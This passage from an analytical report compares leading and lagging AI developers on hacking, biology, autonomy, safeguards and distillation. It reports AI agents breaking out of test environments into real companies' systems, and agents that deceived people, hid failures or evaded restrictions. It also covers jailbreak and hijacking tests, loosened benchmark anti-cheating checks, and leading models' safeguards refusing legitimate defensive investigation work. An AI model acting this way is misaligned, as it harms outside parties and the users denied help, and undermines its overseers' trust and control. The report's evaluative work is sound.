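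Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack ordinary, up-to-date software. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser some time before they reach users. GLM-5.3 was able to build attacks from the fixes within that interval, succeeding against six recent Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user who loaded a malicious page could have lost files and passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users, so this capability is dangerous even though stronger models exist.

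The experiment shows that an attacker may not need a model that can find flaws by itself. A laggard's model can do harm by exploiting flaws that other people or stronger models have already discovered. The experiment does not show that GLM-5.3 could have found these flaws by itself, since the published fixes pointed to them.

In most of the government comparisons above, the testers switched off the leaders' safeguards to measure full ability. The public gets those models with safeguards on, and Mythos Preview went only to a limited group. The best hacking tool available to an ordinary criminal may therefore be a laggard's open-weight model, even when several closed models are more capable.

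### Missing evidence on biology

There appears to be no comparable public estimate, for 2025 or 2026, of how many months laggards trail in the biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. AISI tested only hacking in its July study and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but scored only whether it answered and in how much detail. A wrong answer would have scored the same as an equally detailed correct one, so the results are evidence about the model's safeguards, not its ability.

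General science tests are a weak substitute. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly below GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap was a little wider on harder, olympiad-style science problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%. These scores suggest that laggards have most of the leaders' textbook knowledge, but they don't show whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work, where someone may know the theory and still fail.

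Overall capability gives a rough indication of laggards' biological capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for weapons-related capability, but it had not confirmed this. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of a six-month-old model, released seven months after Opus 4. If biological skill had kept pace with overall skill, laggards would have passed Opus 4's level by then, though that level may have been below the threshold. This estimate is uncertain because the lag varies by skill. GLM-5.2 was level with a four-month-old model in hacking, and its lag in biology could differ from its overall lag by more than those two months.

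Better evidence would come from an experiment in which novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks with a leader's model, a laggard's model or only an internet search. Comparing the groups would show how much each model helps. The trial would take far longer than an automated hacking test, and laggards might release a new model before it finished.

### Partial evidence on autonomy

Losing control of a model is more plausible if it can pursue a goal over a long period, correct its mistakes and work around obstacles without help. The Last Ones tests some of this, because a model must carry out many linked steps. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven on this test, which could mean that laggards are further behind in sustained work than in individual skills. But AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of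 a long plan.

METR's time horizons measure autonomy more directly, by the length of task that a model can complete. *How far behind are open models* draws on them, among other sources, for its 17-benchmark comparison, which put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. That range covers several kinds of test, so it does not measure the lag in autonomy alone, but it suggests that open-weight models could be further behind on long tasks than public scores imply.

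Z.ai's own figures make GLM-5.3 look much closer to the frontier. PostTrainBench asks an AI agent to improve another model through further training, which makes it relevant to AI that speeds up its own development. *GLM-5.3* reports a score of 39.8 for the model, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2, compared with 41.8 for the best model tested. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, GLM-5.3 scored 42.5 and the best model 48.8. Z.ai altered some of the checks against cheating on both tests because, it says, they rejected valid work. Unless the results are independently repeated, they are weak evidence that the lag in autonomy is short.

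None of these tests measures whether a laggard's model could escape its developer's control and stay free. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators, whereas American companies have had such incidents. This difference fits the view that the most capable models are the hardest to control, but it could also reflect how closely each company watches its models and how much it discloses.

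## How careful the laggards are, and how careful the leaders are

A laggard's model adds less to misuse if it refuses to help people who mean harm. In July 2026, CAISI sent 30 requests for help with hacking to GLM-5.2, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse, and picked the one that worked best. Even with that one, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

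GLM-5.2 behaved differently when the prompt didn't mention a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. The model therefore seems to react to malicious wording more than to dangerous work, and an attacker can get past that safeguard by not stating a motive. But refusing all such work would hinder security researchers, who build exploits to show that a flaw needs fixing.

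GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent act against its user. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it held out longer against tailored attacks than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed models. Because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, these results don't reflect any filters on Z.ai's hosted service, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on.

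Kimi K3 did no better. UK AISI and CAISI report that, in their tests, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive hacking. They first published this finding on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so the weakness did not depend on anyone modifying the model.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, a leader's model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", which contradicts the frontier-only rule.

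But some leaders have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI measured the cost of breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two models, each of which works on many kinds of harmful request. Across the audits as a whole, Anthropic and OpenAI differ from all other developers more clearly than leaders differ from laggards.

### Safety grades beside capability

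The Future of Life Institute's grades cover more companies than the audits do. The table shows these grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, beside the capability estimates from the earlier sections. Of the six graded areas, "risk assessment" mainly covers testing for dangerous abilities, and "current harms" includes results on safety benchmarks, user privacy and military use.

| Developer | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Capability in 2026 |
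|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | Leader |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Leader |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Leader, least securely |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | About two months behind in April |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | About six months behind in June |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | F | C− | Behind, no separate estimate |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | Near the frontier in July, less clear since |
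| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | About eight months behind in spring |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Behind, no separate estimate |

The three leaders' safety grades average 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six companies. The leaders also have the top three grades, which would happen only once in 84 times if care and capability were unrelated. The most capable companies are therefore also the most careful, though money may explain both.

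The connection is weak among the other six companies. xAI was probably closer to the frontier than Z.ai or Alibaba when the institute published its grades, yet it scored lower than both. The pattern also depends on what the experts graded. The leaders score far above the Chinese companies on risk assessment, but on current harms Z.ai and Alibaba score only just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta.

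xAI is the clearest case of a developer near the frontier with a poor rating. Besides finding no meaningful safety team, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found large gaps in its testing, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. xAI has set danger thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release. A threshold of that kind does not constrain the company.

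The result of the frontier-only rule depends heavily on whether xAI still counts as a leader. The lowest score among the leaders is 2.01 without xAI and 0.65 with it, while the lowest among all nine companies is Mistral's 0.33. If xAI counts, the least careful leader is about as careless as a typical laggard, and the frontier-only rule is hardly more reassuring than the weakest-link rule.

Google DeepMind's place among the careful companies is also uncertain. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings of risk management, Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33%, but Google DeepMind scored only 20%, below Meta's 22% and just above xAI's 18%. SaferAI scored it low because its policies contained few firm commitments, even though some of its safety research was good. SaferAI and the other experts therefore agreed on the top two companies but not on the third.

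The grades give only weak evidence on whether falling behind makes a company less careful, as it seemed to for some players in the laboratory race. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, the grades of xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and OpenAI fell, while Meta's rose. Of the four companies in this group that trail the leaders or may trail them, three got lower grades and one got a higher grade. The newer edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct did not.

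The index does not grade Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the open-weight model closest to the frontier in December. The test of Kimi K3's safeguards is the main evidence about how careful Moonshot is.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai has a D− and no published safety framework, but it provided the best example of restraint by a laggard. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. At first only a small group of partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release before. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight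 models.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. These measures were meant to allow legitimate work, such as fixing bugs or teaching security. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

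Z.ai released the weights on August 28. The licence terms in *GLM-5.3* let people run the model on their own machines, train it further and use it commercially. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. A small criminal group faces no such requirement and would be unlikely to obey a licence anyway.

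The safeguards that came with the weights were weak. In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. An attacker would choose the technique that works every time, so the top of that range matters more than the bottom. The finding comes from a competitor, but it is consistent with CAISI's results on GLM-5.2.

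The two-week delay was short, between 7% and 12% of GLM-5.3's estimated lag of four to seven months in hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. In the earlier worked example's terms, Z.ai delayed the start of the laggard's risk by half a month but left its monthly hazard much the same.

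Even so, the case is evidence that not all laggards are indifferent to safety. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June without publishing a safety framework for it. Two months later it had a model that was much better at building exploits, and it delayed releasing the weights. Perhaps developers become more careful as their own models become more dangerous. If so, some laggards have been careless because their models were not very dangerous, and they will become more careful as they approach the leaders.

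A less generous explanation is that the delay was for publicity, since announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately is good advertising. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, and Baptista and Chen quote Wagner comparing its programme to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos. One delay is not enough to tell whether the company was being cautious or seeking publicity. A longer delay, or a decision not to release some later model, would be stronger evidence of caution because the company would be giving up more.

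### When leaders' models broke into real systems

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have the four best grades in the index. In 2026, models from all four entered real outside systems during tests. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and hacked into outside systems on their own.

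An agent from OpenAI, one of the leaders, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. GLM-5.2 is a laggard's model with weak safeguards. The case shows that strict safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July 30 and September 9. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

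Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

At Anthropic, people made an ordinary configuration error, and the models then failed to stop when they met signs that the targets were real. Either better isolation or more cautious models would have prevented the harm. Withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent such accidents, because they happen on the developer's own computers, often before release. The danger of losing control therefore begins when a leader first runs a new system, months before any laggard has one like it.

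The incidents also give reason to doubt that the safety gap between leaders and laggards is as wide as the grades suggest. The earlier example gave the careful leader a monthly hazard of 0.1% and the careless laggard 1%. If the leader's hazard were 0.5%, half the laggard's, it would contribute about as much to the first year's risk (5.8%, compared with the laggard's 5.9%), because the leader is above the threshold for twice as long. These figures are still invented, and nobody can derive a hazard of disaster from a few break-ins.

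Counting such incidents is a bad way to rank companies, because a developer that never tests its models' hacking skills will never have a break-in during a hacking test. These incidents happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which the index rewards companies for running. ChinaTechNews also links to a case, uncovered by independent security researchers, in which Kimi K3 appears to have left a test environment. That is less serious than permanently escaping an operator's control, which Reuters found no Chinese model had done, but it suggests that models from outside the leading companies also cross such boundaries.

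### What the grades leave out

The index's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before Anthropic's disclosures and Z.ai's delay, so its grades could not reflect the leaders' failures or the laggard's restraint.

The rankings also depend a good deal on disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they hold the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave reviewers evidence they lacked for the other four companies. Z.ai scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba, which did not answer, and that difference is too small to show which of the two is more careful.

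A company's written policy can also be a poor guide to what it does. The reviewers found that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the agreement of top executives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. They still kept the highest grades because the other companies had promised even less.

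Chinese developers are careful partly because the state requires it. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation, since none of them has published a framework of its own. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web, says that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. If the companies do only what the rules require, this could help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba got a C− for current harms and an F for risk assessment.

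eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, because they also cover governance and transparency. For misuse, an audit of the model is better evidence than the company's overall grade. For loss of control, the most relevant area is what the index calls existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. On the risk for which the frontier matters most, even the most careful leaders did badly.

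The grades also depend little on how a developer releases its models. Only one of the 37 indicators concerns whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with the weights can do. Of the measures Z.ai described for GLM-5.3, request screening, monitoring and user checks work only when Z.ai or a cooperative host runs the model. Only the training to refuse is built into the weights, and users can remove it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts and did not modify its weights, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

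An open-weight developer's most important decision is whether to release a model above a danger threshold at all. A binding rule on such releases would probably prevent more misuse than better refusal training, but by June 2026 none of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had published a full safety framework that could contain such a rule.

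## How much distillation closes the gap

A laggard can catch up partly through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The US government believes this is the main reason Chinese models have drawn closer to American ones, but several people who train open-weight models think it matters much less. If the government is right, leaders could lengthen the lag considerably by guarding their models better, but otherwise doing so would change little.

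### What a laggard can take from a stronger model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before writing each one, it gives every possible token a probability. In the original form of distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). Suppose a sentence begins "The patient has a", and the teacher gives "fever" a probability of 0.6, "cough" 0.3 and "rash" 0.1. If q is the student's probability for each word, training adjusts the student to reduce

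loss = −[0.6 log q(fever) + 0.3 log q(cough) + 0.1 log q(rash)].

This method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. A single written answer might contain only the word "fever", while the probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to produce other words, so the student learns more from each example. But the method requires the teacher's weights or an interface that reveals the probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that the interfaces of closed models do not reveal enough of the probabilities for this.

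Outsiders therefore train mostly on a closed model's written answers. They send it many prompts, save the replies and train the student model to predict them token by token. The most valuable replies include the model's reasoning, the steps it writes before answering. A bare answer to a hard mathematics problem does little to teach a student how to solve the next one. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judges that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

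A provider can hide its model's reasoning from developers who would distill it. Google's Gemini used to display its reasoning, and according to Interconnects, Google probably hid it for fear of distillation. Users can still ask a model to explain a finished answer step by step, but the explanation is a reconstruction and may differ from the steps the model took.

A stronger model can also act as a grader in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The teacher might, for example, mark essays against a list of criteria. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a more powerful version in which the teacher assesses every token the student writes, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole attempt. Alibaba reported that this method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement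 learning for its Qwen3 models, with better results. But it requires the teacher's probabilities, so developers mostly use their own models as teachers.

Finally, the teacher can write the training tasks, and the student then learns by attempting them.

| What the laggard takes | What it needs | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every token | The teacher's weights or an unusually open interface | Generally not |
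| Written answers | Ordinary access and good prompts | Yes |
| Written reasoning | The model's intermediate steps | Only partly, if the provider hides them |
| Grades for the student's attempts | A query for each attempt | Yes, but at high cost |
| Training tasks | Ordinary access and a way to check solutions | Yes |

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results were discouraging for imitators. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks the training data did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not most of its ability. Starting from a better base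 model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

Two years later, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. It used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of four of these models, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is the graduate-level science test.

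| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine tenths of R1's score on each of the three tests. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA, a test with four options per question, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Procedures for solving familiar kinds of math problems seem to fit into a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge does.

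Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's full output probabilities, but Hugging Face classifies the method as ordinary training on text R1 generated. The difference matters because outsiders can collect a closed model's text but not its full output probabilities. However, R1 showed its full reasoning, and the leading developers now usually hide their models' reasoning.

DeepSeek's report on R1 also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Distillation worked much better, bringing the model to 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA, compared with 47.0% and 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone. The result is weaker evidence about a laggard's largest model, which has no teacher to copy on problems that no available model can solve.

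The gains are less certain across a wide range of skills. Epoch AI compared how much computing power developers would need to reach the same scores with and without distillation. For the R1 students, distillation reduced the computing power needed severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, so any single benchmark is a poor guide. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. But distillation was only one part of its training, so it could account for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold even when the student has to keep a broad set of skills.

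A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, reports that leading open projects have found it very hard to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. Training on some teachers' answers can even make the student worse. So even with unlimited access to the best closed model, a laggard would still need to do research to use its answers well.

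### Whether safe behaviour comes along

Distillation would matter less for misuse if student models also learned to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, but reports no test of this claim. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) says it is unclear whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them, and suggests that CAISI investigate.

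Distillation cannot transfer safeguards such as the filters that run beside a closed model, because they are not part of the answers the student model is trained on. Refusals can transfer if the training data contains them, but a developer that asks the closed model only for coding help will collect few refusals and can delete those.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning was less safe than the original Llama, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Distillation meant to improve the student's skill had weakened its existing safeguards. But R1's own safeguards were weak, so the result does not settle what a student would learn from a teacher with stronger safeguards.

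A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the same original model, trained on those numbers, also came to favor owls. The effect generally failed when teacher and student started from different base models. A laggard that trains its own base model on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to acquire Claude's caution by accident.

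A laggard could also deliberately copy some caution from a leading model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those topics. The same technique could presumably teach a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. If so, a laggard that copies skills but not refusals is choosing to be careless, since it could have copied both.

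A leader's filters may keep dangerous skills out of laggards' training data as well as away from attackers. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about building exploits.

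Two results from Z.ai's models count against this as a general explanation. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, though blocked answers should have left it further behind in hacking. Its successor, GLM-5.3, then improved sharply at building exploits, which Z.ai attributed to more of its own later-stage training. Filters may therefore delay laggards that rely on copying without stopping those that can train the skill themselves.

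### Reported campaigns

Anthropic published the most detailed company report on distillation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the traffic to them by matching IP addresses, account data and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and linked others to senior Moonshot staff. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

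MiniMax's distillation campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A laggard can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost immediately, although training on them takes much longer.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating in January 2025 whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT's outputs, and OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee in February 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms for large-scale distillation early that year.

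A report in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, added a later and larger campaign that Anthropic had attributed to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* gives these figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
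| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |

Alibaba's total covers only April 22 to June 5, 2026, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. SCSP warns that all these numbers are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the accused companies and used its February account to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But the numbers cover only what Anthropic detected on its own services, so the true totals could be higher.

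The volumes for MiniMax and Moonshot are large enough to be useful. In his newsletter, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two companies together. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of similar training data, and the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 needed about 4 billion. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train those distilled models, and Lambert expects them to have had a negligible effect on its next model.

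NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8, alleges that six companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024. The six are the three that Anthropic had named in February, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and that Z.ai took data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

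The advisory is stronger evidence that distillation happened than that it was decisive. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred that the Chinese government was aware of the distillation but presented no direct evidence that it directed it. The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1's first release in January 2025, so GPT-5 could have influenced only later versions.

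Fable 5 launched only 37 days before Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Lambert thinks this was too late for Fable 5 to have had much effect, because training on a teacher's answers comes near the start of a long process. Moonshot could still have collected Fable 5's answers and used some of them in late training. So the agencies may be right that Moonshot used Fable 5, and Lambert may also be right that it gained little.

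None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

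The charge of a double standard has some merit. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and that Nvidia built its recent Nemotron models in large part on outputs from Chinese open-weight models. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing made the reverse accusation in July. The legal complaint against the Chinese companies is mainly about how they gained access, but the legitimacy of that access makes no difference to the length of the lag.

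### How many months it accounts for

No public source reliably estimates how many months distillation takes off the gap. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a US official as saying that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, but a widely used technique may still bring only a small benefit.

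Anthropic holds that the laggards' progress depends "in significant part" on what they take from American models. The best argument for this view is that the laggards are short of computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, yet the best Chinese models trail by only months. Something must make up for most of that difference, and distillation is one of the few shortcuts that help poorer developers much more than richer ones. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

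A rough conversion shows what such a saving could be worth. Suppose more chips and better methods together multiply a laggard's effective computing power by k each year. A technique that reduces the power it needs by a factor of s then brings it to a given capability earlier by

12 × log s / log k months.

Assuming k is 10, a twofold saving shortens the lag by 3.6 months, a threefold saving by 5.7 and a fivefold saving by 8.4. Most estimates of the whole lag are about this long, so losing distillation entirely could roughly double the lag.

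That is probably too high, because a laggard that lost access would turn to substitutes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese developers could pay human experts at home to write down their solutions, as American developers do, but copy from models because it is cheaper and quicker. Zyphra also distils from other models, so the essay draws on experience but defends a practice that benefits the company.

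The essay also argues that distillation mostly prepares a model for the training that matters more. A student model cannot learn by trial and error if it never succeeds, and a teacher model's examples help it until some attempts succeed. Most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without such examples, though less efficiently. Developers can also have a model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts.

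Published training methods fit this description. According to a summary by Interconnects, Z.ai trained GLM-5 on written examples in one stage, then used reinforcement learning in three more, for reasoning, work as an agent and general behaviour. Lambert expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. Distillation still helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

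Others give more credit to efficiency. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who says Chinese developers made one central calculation in language models about ten times more efficient. Efficiency and distillation may both help explain the narrowing gap, because a developer short of chips has reason to use both.

The reported distillation campaigns don't clearly support either view. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest, even though it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the developers in Anthropic's February account. MiniMax had at least 80 times as many but did not pull ahead of the others. However, DeepSeek allegedly also drew on Gemini, GPT and Grok models, so its exchanges with Claude may be a small share of what it collected.

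Trends over time are no more conclusive. In SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The alleged campaigns were under way while the gap grew. They may have done little, or the gap might have grown faster without them. SCSP cautions that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

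A controlled experiment could separate the effect of distilling leaders' models from the effects of other training. Researchers would take one strong base model and train one copy on a leader's answers, a second on answers from human experts and a third on answers from open-weight models. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy finished only slightly ahead, distillation from the leaders would be useful but not essential. If it finished far ahead, researchers could convert the difference in scores into months of frontier progress to estimate how much of the gap distillation closes. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study related questions, including whether open-weight models already provide the same help.

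The leaders' release decisions provide an easier test. If laggards depend on distillation, they should take longer to match skills that a leader keeps from the public. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, yet within months Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it on ExploitBench. One case is not conclusive, particularly since Z.ai may have learned related coding skills from models sold to the public. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese developers can advance only by copying.

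### Why copying leaves a laggard behind

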